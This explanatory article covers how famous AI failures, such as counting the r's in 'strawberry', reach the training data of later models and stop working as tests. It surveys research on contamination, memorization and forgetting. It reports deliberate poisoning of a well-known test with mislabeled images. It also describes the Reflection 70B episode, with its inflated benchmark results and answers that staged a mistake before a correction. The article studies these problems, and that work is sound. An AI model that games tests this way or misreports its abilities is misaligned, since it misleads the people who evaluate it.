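# How famous AI failures enter training data and stop working as tests

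## What a viral failure is and what it was meant to show

A viral failure is a question or task that people share widely because a well-known AI model got it wrong. The best-known example, from 2024, is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The answer is three, but chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini often answered two. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

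Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, preserves some of the exchanges from that August. In one that Kit Eaton published in *Inc.* magazine, the user spelled out the word and counted three r's. ChatGPT replied that this was a clever way of splitting up the word, but that the number was still two. The writer John Scalzi complained that even after a user had got a chatbot to agree that there were three, it gave the wrong number again when asked the same question in the same conversation.

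Almost everyone who asked a language model how many Rs are in "strawberry" wanted a wrong answer to show other people. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) puts the number who truly needed a computer's help with the question at "probably zero". Sarkar thinks such failures spread because they are compact, absurd and plainly wrong to anyone who reads them. Posts and articles that quote the wrong answer, "two", generally also give the right one, "three", because the joke doesn't work without it. Anyone who collects web text to train the next model therefore collects the question with its correct answer.

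### Tokens, and why letters are hard

A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, which are chunks that occur often in writing and are usually several letters long, and passes the model a number for each one. This saves computation, because a model writes by predicting one token after another. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) calculates that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, needs six predictions to write "The capital of Spain is Madrid", compared with 25 if it predicted each letter separately.

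Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list how the tokenizer of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, cuts up "strawberry" when the word appears in sixteen slightly different forms. Three of them are enough to show the problem:

| Text | Tokens | r's in each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| strawberry | str / aw / berry | 1, 0, 2 |
| (strawberry | (str / aw / berry | 1, 0, 2 |
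| 'STRAWBERRY | 'S / TR / AW / B / ERRY | 0, 1, 0, 0, 2 |

The numbers that stand for "str" and "berry" have no r's in them. To count correctly, a model has to have learned from its training text that "str" contains one r and "berry" two, and then it has to add. It also has to learn this many times over, because a bracket or a capital letter changes the tokens: the sixteen forms use 22 distinct ones between them. Other tokenizers cut in other places. GPT-4o's gives "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). (Conde and colleagues print the first piece as "str" and credit the three pieces with one, one and two r's, which makes four. People slip on this too.)

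Models pick up spelling, although nobody gives it to them directly. Some defenders of the chatbots nevertheless went so far as to treat the question as meaningless. In Sarkar's description of their view, a chatbot's failure to count letters is about as surprising as its failure to fry an egg. This comparison overstates how hard it is for a chatbot to count letters.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tested whether embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a model's tokens, contain information about spelling. They trained a small classifier to judge from a token's embedding alone whether the token contains a given letter, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 66.7% on a small model of their own and 84.0% on GPT-J, a larger public model. They then retrained the small model after replacing every token in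 its training text with a fixed random string. "Dreams" and "dreaming" still appeared in similar sentences, but their spellings were no longer similar, and the score fell to 53.8%. So part of what a model learns about letters comes from words with related meanings tending to share them.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, examined 16 openly available models and in all of them could identify a word's first, last and most frequent letters from its tokens. About 70% of that information was already present in the embedding. They could not read word length from the word's own tokens, only at the point where the model was about to answer a question about length. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) could not recover any letters from embeddings with a linear classifier, the simple kind that Acharya and colleagues used, and had to switch to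 a more flexible one. That study tested for the letters of single tokens rather than whole words, which may explain some of the difference.

Models have most of the information they need to answer the strawberry question, but putting it together takes work. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) suggests asking the model to list the letters of the word in order, then asking how often r appears in the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered three when asked this way. Even without this help, GPT-4o counted the r's correctly in most of the English words that Conde and colleagues tried.

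### Pretraining, post-training and the cutoff

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict text that comes mostly from the web. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by training it further on chosen examples, human ratings of its answers and tasks that a program can grade automatically. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 in these terms. It says the training data included public text from the internet, data that other models generated, and user data that people sent as feedback or explicitly allowed the company to use.

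Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which little or no text entered the pretraining data. A model's knowledge can become less reliable before that date. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model, one for the end of the training data and one for the end of the period the model covers reliably. For Claude Haiku 4.5 these are July 2025 and February 2025, so the training data runs five months past the point where Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable.

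A model's training may include data collected after its stated cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 as the model's training data cutoff. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the same model, says that the company collected some of the data as late as July 2026, the month of release. Anthropic does not say which stage of training used the late data, though it lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, among the contents. A question that went viral in June 2026 could therefore have reached the model despite the May cutoff.

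### The item and the skill

The strawberry question is an item, meaning one exact test question with its wording and correct answer. People ask it to learn about a skill, the general ability that the item samples, which here is counting any letter in any word.

People inferred from the failure that language models cannot count letters, and often much more. Sarkar records one version: "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!" They infer the reverse from a later success. A post in Sarkar's collection shows an openly available model finding all three r's, under the caption "agi has been achieved" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). The caption is probably sarcastic, but people do seriously infer that a model can now count because it passes a test it used to fail.

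Both inferences generalize from one item to a whole skill. "It cannot count letters" was already too strong in 2024. A commenter on Language Log noticed that the chatbot got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right. Failing on one word shows only that a model does not count reliably. "Now it can" also generalizes from one word, and by the time the model passes, the question is famous, so the answer may be in its training data.

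### Contamination and its rivals

Contamination is the presence of a test item, its answer or a close paraphrase in a model's training data. The term applies whether or not this changed the model's answers.

Before the screenshots spread, the strawberry item was probably rare in such data. Another Language Log commenter guessed that hardly anyone asks this sort of question in writing, since a person who has just typed the word can see how many r's it has. Sarkar quotes a similar remark from Google about another viral failure, in which its search engine recommended eating rocks. Google said practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread. In both cases, the publicity led people to write about the question.

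An answer can also go from wrong to right with no contamination at all:

- The developer may have made a better model, one that handles letters more reliably in general, perhaps because it spells the word out and checks itself before it answers.
- Somebody may have added an instruction or a tool, such as a standing direction to number each letter or a program that does the counting.
- The change may be chance, because a model picks its tokens partly at random, and one Language Log reader saw Gemini offer several drafts of a single reply of which only one had the right number.

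(OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of the self-checking kind, had the codename Strawberry. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* calls the name intentional, but Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Willison (2024) quotes, said that it did not come from the meme and was, as far as the company knew, a complete coincidence.)

These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, as the history of Claude shows. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the late 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which included a warning that Claude can count letters accurately only if it writes a number tag after each one. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, found a similar line in the prompt for Claude 3.7 and called it a "hot fix" for a well-known trap. The line was gone from the prompt for Claude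 4. Breunig asked the new model the strawberry question, got the right answer, and concluded in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the fix into post-training.

That may well be true, but the question he reports trying was the famous one, and a model that had only memorized "strawberry, three" from the web would also have passed.

### The argument in four premises

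Doubts about such passes are about as old as the meme. An article in Sarkar's collection, which he last checked in October 2024, already warned that some models might get the strawberry question right because of their training data and without any real understanding. In full, the argument runs:

1. The item and its correct answer enter the training data of a later model.
2. That exposure is enough to change the model's answer to the item.
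3. The change does not extend to the skill.
4. So a pass on the item is weak evidence that the model has the skill.

Premise 1 is false if the developer collected its data before the question spread, or filtered out the posts that contain it. Rabe and colleagues provide a fairly clear example. They trained pairs of small models on SlimPajama, a dataset from 2023, so the 2024 screenshots cannot have affected the results. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text in the same order, but one had information about spelling built into its embeddings. Given the start of a sentence about the number of r's in "strawberry", the largest model with the spelling information continued with "3", and the matching model without it continued with "2".

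Premise 2 is false if the exposure is too small to matter. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and even a very popular joke is a tiny part of that. Exposure could also make the wrong answer more likely, since everyone who retells the joke repeats the wrong number. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) quotes a reasoning model, which writes out its steps before it answers. The model locates all three r's and then writes, "I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". A model's remark about its own memory is poor evidence of where the "two" came from, which could be the meme or the old problem with tokens.

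Premise 3 is false if what the model learns carries over to other words and letters, which can happen. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to count r's in a few thousand words. It then made far fewer mistakes with m's as well, though it hardly improved on a's. Training on one famous word is much narrower, but a developer whose model is mocked for failing on that word might train it on thousands of different ones. The viral failure would then have led to the model learning the skill, and a pass would show that it can count letters.

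Premise 4 is really the conclusion, and it assumes that models without the skill now pass about as often as models with it, which the other three premises do not quite establish. If exposure only occasionally lets an unskilled model pass, a pass is still some evidence of the skill. Working that spells out the word and numbers each r is also some evidence, although people explaining the joke online have spelled the word out in the same way.

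Premise 4 can also be true when premise 1 is false. The small model that continued with "3" had no viral answer to recall, yet it got only 27.4% of the letter-counting questions right when Rabe and colleagues tested it on a wide range of words. Even before the question was well known, one word was a very small sample of the skill.

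## How a shared failure reaches the training data

Premise 1 is that a viral question and its answer get into the training data of later models. Evidence for it could show that a developer trains on a kind of material, such as forum posts or chat logs, or that a particular question reached a particular model. Developers are fairly open about the kinds of material they use but seldom publish the material itself. So for most of the routes below, there is good evidence that the route exists, but that the strawberry question took it is a guess, though sometimes a very safe one. The closest thing to an admitted case is Reflection 70B, a model from September 2024.

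### Web pages

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Microsoft's figures for a model called MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft crawled about 1.2 trillion pages and kept 794 billion after removing adult and pirate sites. It then added 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A crawl of that size is very likely to include a joke that magazines and blogs covered for months.

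Forum posts are harder to get because a forum can block crawlers, but some companies have gotten around this. In August 2025, according to a Verge report that Willison quotes, Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its posts from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's library of old web pages. Reddit responded by blocking the Archive from most of its site.

Many public pages include both the strawberry question and its answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has a page called *StrawberryEval* that contains little more than the exact question and the guidance "The answer is still 3!" A thread on Google's developer forum gives the answer in its title, *"THERE ARE THREE R'S IN STRAWBERRY" and.. 0827. not o1*.

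A model could learn wrong answers from other pages. Someone jokes in the OpenAI forum thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"* that the word comes from older forms such as "streawberige", which had only two r's, so the model may be "historically accurate". Some people even publish wrong answers on purpose. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the test is now famous enough that Steve Cosman has posted mislabeled pictures to spoil the training data, including one titled "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" that shows a bear on a snowboard.

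Developers also discard a lot of text. Microsoft dropped sites where it found extensive AI-generated content, which might remove some collections of chatbot replies. It also removed near-duplicate pages, so if a hundred sites had copied an article, only a few copies would remain. A magazine's own article about the strawberry question would probably survive both steps.

### Winograd sentences, an early measured case

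*An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of a famous test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, had reached the training data of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Hector Levesque and colleagues had proposed the test in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each of its 273 items asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" is the son, but replacing "heavy" with "weak" makes "he" the man.

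For each item, the researchers took the two main phrases, here "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", and searched the training text for sentences containing both in that order, at most ten tokens apart. They scored every match with BM25, a search-engine formula that raises the score for shared words, especially rare ones, and lowers it for long sentences. They counted any score above zero as an overlap. A sentence about a box that "weighed a ton" scored 26.5 against the item about the son, while an exact copy of the item scored 43.0.

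| Model | Items with an overlap | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 53 of 273 | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| RoBERTa | 252 of 273 | 91.7% | 85.7% |

RoBERTa's training data included the books and Wikipedia text in BERT's training data, plus news and other web text, which probably explains much of the increase from 53 items to 252. The smaller datasets used to fine-tune each model may also account for some of it, because the researchers searched those too.

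The overlap figures are more reliable than the accuracy gap. For RoBERTa, only 21 items had no match, so 85.7% accuracy on them means 18 right and three wrong. Two more right answers would have raised its accuracy on those items above its accuracy on the overlapping ones. Emami and colleagues also warn that the overlapping items may have been easier. Overlap as they define it is weaker than contamination, since a sentence about a heavy box is not a paraphrase of the item about the son.

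Some items did turn up word for word, often where somebody was discussing the Winograd test itself. One text invited readers to check whether they were "as intelligent as a human" and then printed an item with both of its possible endings. This is how a viral failure would spread too: people quote the item because it is famous. (How many exact copies there were is unclear. The researchers write that 26 of the 29 items with a score above 35 had one, but their own table lists 236 such items for RoBERTa.)

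The closest matches did not seem to help RoBERTa, whose accuracy was 2.6 points lower on the items that scored above 35 than on the others. Emami and colleagues suggest this is because a copied Winograd sentence is still ambiguous. Someone who has memorized the sentence about the man and his son still has to work out who was heavy. The strawberry question is different because it usually appears with its answer.

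### Screenshots

People often share viral failures as screenshots of a chat window. A crawler that saves only text misses what is in a screenshot, but people tend to type the contents out again. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) includes a screenshot of a chatbot answering the strawberry question. Both the caption and the image description for readers who cannot see the picture include the model's first count of two r's and its correction to three, so a text-only crawler that saved the article would get the whole exchange twice. Posts and comments on Language Log in 2024 also quoted chatbots' replies as text.

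Models can also write such descriptions. According to a technical report that Willison quotes, the developers of Qwen-Image, an image generator, had another model write detailed descriptions of the images in its training data. Some developers also train question-answering models directly on images. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, trained its Inkling model on text, images, audio and video. Either method could pick up a viral screenshot, but nothing in these accounts shows that one did, and the captions and replies are a more likely route.

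### Chat logs

People who hear about a viral failure try it themselves, and some developers train on what their users type. OpenAI says the training data for o3 and o4-mini, two of its 2025 models, includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on openness, quotes this sentence and gives OpenAI a 0 for explaining how it acquires data. Anthropic says it uses user data for training only when users sent feedback or gave explicit permission.

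A log can contain the right answer even when the chatbot got the question wrong. For example, if OpenAI kept and used the conversation that Kit Eaton published, it had the user's correct count next to ChatGPT's wrong one.

The best figures on developers' access to such prompts concern Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated, from how often each company's models took part, that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena prompts and OpenAI 20.4%. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena can record every prompt the site sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers often have to rely on public data or ask the Arena for 20% of the data involving their models.

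Singh and colleagues suggest that puzzles such as the strawberry question may be over-represented on the Arena because many of its visitors are software developers. Prompts are also repeated. In a sample that the Arena had sent to Cohere, the AI company where most of the researchers worked, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, though some of these were presumably greetings. A developer that collected one month's prompts would have seen a fair number of the next month's.

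To measure how much the Arena data helped, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of the training mix that came from the Arena. They compared each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, using GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the copy with 70% Arena data did no better than the copy with none (65.9% against 66.5%).

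So developers have access to the prompts and a reason to train on them. Singh and colleagues say that some likely do, but they do not show it, and Cohere competes with those companies. They also point out that a developer could instead use a few of the prompts as examples for generating similar ones. A strawberry prompt might then become a question about another word.

### Annotators and public contributions

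Developers pay people, often through data vendors, to write prompts and good answers for post-training. OpenAI's mention of "human trainers" is evidence that such people supply training data. It is a plausible inference that they copy viral questions, since someone hired to think of questions that trip up a chatbot will probably think of the famous ones.

Something similar happened with the Winograd test. The paid writers for Winogrande, a later collection of about 44,000 problems of the same type, saw classic Winograd sentences before writing new ones. Emami and colleagues think this may have influenced what they wrote, and note that the problems often keep the old form of two clauses joined by a word like "because". These writers were imitating a famous format for a test, which doesn't show that anyone put the strawberry question into a chatbot's training data.

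Members of the public can also submit a test directly to a developer. OpenAI runs Evals, an open-source program for testing language models, and outsiders can add to its public collection of tests. On the program's download page, OpenAI says that contributors release their tests and data under the MIT license, which lets other people reuse them, and that it "reserves the right to use this data in future service improvements". It also says there that staff "actively review these evals when considering improvements to upcoming models". In its guide for contributors, OpenAI asks for tests "on which to improve our models going forward".

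Training on a contributed test and its answers would fit these terms. But a company can also use a test to improve its models by running it on each new version and fixing any weak skills it finds. OpenAI does not specify in the terms which it does. Other developers could also train on the tests, since the collection is public and the license allows it.

### Models that already know the answer

A growing share of training data is synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. If that model has learned that "strawberry" contains three r's, it can pass this on to a new model whose developer never collected any posts about the question.

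Talkie, a language model that Willison describes, had this problem because its developers wanted it to know nothing of the modern world. They pretrained it only on English text from before 1931. To turn it into a chatbot, they first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it toward replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored well, and finally on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The team named accidental modern knowledge from the Claude models as a major challenge. After this training, one smaller version wrote in listicles, a modern format.

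A judge can influence a new model's answers without writing any text. If the judge has learned the strawberry answer and gives higher scores to replies of "three", training will push the new model toward "three".

Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without copying the outputs of other companies' models, which would block one route for a shared failure to reach the training data. Anthropic does train on data from other models, but does not say whether any of it concerns a viral question.

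### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open-source model in the world. He had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to write a first answer, look for mistakes in it and give a corrected one. VentureBeat (2024) reported at the launch that the demonstration website suggested questions to visitors, including how many r's are in "strawberry" and whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Shumer told VentureBeat that his training data was "entirely custom" and came from Glaive, a company that produces synthetic data.

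The screenshot of the corrected strawberry count in The Decoder's article came from Shumer. According to the caption, he "used examples like this to train the reflection model". This is the closest to an admission that a developer trained a model on a viral failure. It is not conclusive, because the wording is The Decoder's and "examples like this" could mean other questions with the same pattern of error and correction.

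OthersideAI had checked the training data for contamination with a tool that looks for overlap with benchmark test sets. The tool would not have flagged a strawberry example, because the question is not in MMLU or the other benchmarks that Shumer reported. A developer can therefore honestly report clean data even after training on a well-known trick question.

Outside testers could not reproduce the model's scores, and The Decoder reports that Shumer conceded in October that the model had not reached them. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem along with the model, training data and code. According to VentureBeat (2024), Chaudhary had found a bug that inflated some results. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. He also reported no significant overlap between the training data and the benchmarks. A Reddit user who looked through the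 released data found many instances of the phrase "as an AI language model", a sign that ChatGPT may have written much of it.

VentureBeat's account does not mention the strawberry question, so it neither confirms nor contradicts The Decoder's caption.

The model's behavior fits the caption fairly well. Xe Iaso asked a compressed copy of the released model the strawberry question and wrote in *Reflection is cooked* that it "got it wrong but still got it correct." The model spelled the word S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-Y, leaving out an r, and counted two r's. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, repeated the misspelling, and concluded that there were three.

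The second spelling doesn't support the answer "three". Iaso blames tokens, which may explain the missing r but not the correct number. A model that had learned the sequence "two, wait, three" from examples would reply this way. Another possibility is that Llama could have answered correctly from the start. When Iaso asked for 2 + 2, the model wrote 3 before correcting itself to 4, so it had apparently learned in training to start with a mistake even when it didn't need to make one.

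Iaso ran the downloaded model on a laptop, which had an advantage over using the demonstration website. Users suspected that the website was secretly passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Chaudhary denied this, but a correct answer from the website was still doubtful evidence about Reflection.

### Dates and live search

Training cutoffs can rule out some of these routes. The car wash question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away, spread in mid-February 2026. Anthropic lists January 2026 as the training data cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8 and May 28, 2026 as its release date. If the cutoff is accurate, the pretraining data cannot include posts about the question. But Anthropic could have added examples in post-training during the more than three months before the release. For Claude Opus 5, it did use some data from after the stated cutoff.

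The same reasoning applies to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, since Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also gives January 2026 as their cutoff. Claude Opus 5's cutoff is in May, so the question could also have been in its pretraining data.

A newly released model may have been pretrained on much older data. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (Yesilyurt, 2026), a guide for search marketers, reports from Google's documentation that Gemini 3.5 Flash has a cutoff of January 2025. The car wash question spread three months before Google released the model in May 2026, but more than a year after its pretraining data ended.

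Such a model may still answer correctly by searching the web, as many chatbots can. The software sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from the results along with the user's question. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but someone who reads only the final answer can't tell whether the model looked it up or learned it. Search can supply the answer within hours of the first article about a failure, but only while it is switched on. Training takes weeks or months. A test of what a model has learned therefore has to run without search, and a screenshot of a correct answer usually doesn't show whether search was on.

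In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* (2026), Marina Danilevsky, a senior research scientist at the company, discusses the car wash question and another about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup is upside down, but chatbots declared it impossible to drink from. Danilevsky said that readers who tried either question at home would no longer see the failure. She explained that both examples had become useless as tests once they were on Reddit: "It's been learned."

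Danilevsky works on language models and may well be right, but she gives no measurement to support her claim, and she doesn't name a model or say when the answers changed. In the same interview, she explains that a model learns nothing from its mistakes until its developer trains it again, and that a single correction competes with millions of other pieces of data. For her claim to hold, developers must have retrained their models after the Reddit posts appeared, and the posts must have been enough to change the answers. A chatbot that searched Reddit would give the same impression without any new training.

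Her colleague Chris Hay offers another possible reason for a correct answer. He told IBM that the models that fail the car wash question are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, so a reader who tried it on a larger model with thinking switched on might never have seen the failure.

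## What repeated exposure teaches a model

A model can train on a question and its answer and still get the question wrong. Premise 2 is that exposure to a viral failure is enough to change a later model's answer. Researchers can test this by adding some of a test's questions, with the right answers, to a model's training text, then comparing the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on the ones they left out. These experiments use ordinary test questions and models far smaller than today's chatbots, so the exact numbers don't apply to the strawberry question, but the general patterns probably do.

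### Copies, model size and the amount of other text

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, set 10,000 aside, and inserted others at random points in the training text, between 4 and 144 times each. Every model in the table below trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 model. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

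| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

(Elsewhere the researchers give 36 copies where their table has 32.)

Four copies raised the largest model's accuracy by about 16 points and the smallest model's by about 6. The larger model had also trained on more text, which should have weakened the effect. When the researchers trained both models on the same 7 billion tokens, the larger gained 20 points and the smaller gained 5. In their preliminary tests, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

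Both patterns were already known. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that language models can reproduce more of their training text word for word when the models are larger and when the text has more copies.

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) measured how two public models' recall of a passage varied with the number of copies in the training data. They gave each model 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 64 tokens it produced into the original ones. Recall improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 helped about as much as going from 1 to 10. Simple, repetitive passages needed fewer copies to be memorized.

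The amount of other text also matters. Twelve copies of a question gave the smallest model in the table an 18-point advantage when it was trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, but no measurable advantage at 15 times the optimal amount. Developers now commonly train on far more text than the optimal amount, so this result counts against premise 2 for rare questions.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger version of the experiment, using models with 1 or 8 billion parameters trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers planted test questions, book passages and invented biographies in the training data, each 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained a matching model without any of the planted text. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA (trivia), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and PIQA (everyday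 physics). The same number of copies generally had less effect in a model trained on 500 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones.

After training on 16 copies of a biography, the larger Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens could pick out a missing detail almost every time, given the rest of the text. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, over 100 times as many, so matching that density would take more than 1,600 copies. This estimate is crude because a bigger model should need fewer copies, and nobody has shown that the effect weakens in exact proportion to the amount of training data. But 1,600 pages is not many for a joke as popular as the strawberry question. An obscure failure that a few dozen people shared might have no effect on the model.

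### How models forget

Extra text weakens the effect because models forget. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, about 2.5 billion tokens, then on a second such amount with the questions inserted, and then on clean text. After 2.5 billion clean tokens, the model still did better on the questions it had seen, regardless of the number of copies. After five times as much clean text, it had no advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. Some of the advantage remained when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new ones, so new text seems important for forgetting.

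Part of the cause is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate, which controls how large each step is, and λ is the strength of the decay. With a constant learning rate, a fraction (1 − γλ)ⁿ of an update remains after n more steps. For example, if γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps.

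In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues used it to make cautious estimates for models they couldn't retrain. They think Meta's large model Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

The researchers also tested forgetting in OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They trained a partly trained version on four copies of every question from four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. They then resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and the gain shrank by 87%.

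Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The longer training almost erased the advantage from four copies, which was about one point, compared with 16 for the model of similar size in the table. Much of the advantage from 144 copies remained, at 19 points.

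The timing of the copies also matters. Wei and colleagues found that a model did not remember planted text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and that text that appeared only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than text spread across the whole run. Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread copies had a stronger effect than copies that happened to fall late. The results may differ because Bordt and colleagues compared questions whose copies were scattered at random, and did not pack every copy into the final stretch.

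Both results suggest that a model is likely to memorize a viral question. Posts about it come from many different pages, so copies should be scattered through pretraining, where each one reinforces what the model learned from earlier ones. If developers also include the question in post-training, which comes last, even a few examples could have a large effect, and little training would follow to erase it.

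Duan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that forgetting is ever complete. They tracked a model's recall of complex passages it had seen only once. The model never memorized most of them, but its recall of the rest did not fade on average over later training. It seemed to forget some passages and then recalled them without seeing them again, and adding random noise to the weights could also restore them. They tested whether the model could recite 64 tokens, which is quite different from choosing the right answer to a question, and Bordt and colleagues warn against extending their own results beyond benchmark questions. Still, a model that fails a question it once saw may not have permanently forgotten the answer.

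### Why reposts with small changes add up

People rarely repost a joke word for word, and developers remove many exact duplicates from their data. Neither fact does much to prevent memorization.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted made-up passages of 100 tokens into public-domain books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Some passages appeared ten times unchanged. Others appeared ten times with a few tokens replaced in each new version. The researchers then used a statistical test of whether a passage had been in the training data, for which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection:

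| What the model saw | Score |
| --- | --- |
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced in each new version | 0.68 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced in each new version | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Ten slightly different versions of a text left almost as strong a trace in the model as ten identical ones. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, the versions still reinforced each other. Replacements that made sense in context weakened the memory less than other replacements did, and people who retell a joke usually change it in ways that make sense.

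Many developers delete repeated passages only when at least 50 tokens match exactly. The strawberry question and its answer together are much shorter than that, so two articles could quote them in full and this filter would not remove either quotation.

A stricter filter may not be enough either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found 151,598 passages in the training data of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that it could complete, writing the next 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of them.

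The model had mostly learned the passages it could still complete after exact copies were removed from its training data from near-copies. One was the sentence from the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". The model had never seen that version, but the original is widely reproduced. Liu and colleagues found something very similar still in the data for every such passage they looked up. When they deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the share of passages the model could complete fell to about 1%, and the remaining ones tended to be predictable patterns such as lists of months.

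Researchers also tried teaching models a text without showing it to them intact. One method was to switch letters between upper and lower case at random, which changes the tokens, as it does for "strawberry" and "STRAWBERRY". After fine-tuning on many altered versions, models could often write out the original. Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated the finding during pretraining, and their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen them verbatim.

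Rewording can be a bigger obstacle. Models that Wei and colleagues trained on paraphrased MMLU questions did no better than chance on the originals. Paraphrased biographies worked much better. Given only a person's name, the larger model recalled details more accurately after training on paraphrases than after training on identical copies. The strawberry answer is probably more like a detail in a biography, since it is one short fact that people state in many ways. The question also stays much the same from post to post.

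### Posts that quote the wrong answer

When a post quotes both the correct answer and an AI's mistake, readers know which one the writer is mocking, but a model in pretraining learns to predict all of the text, including the mistake.

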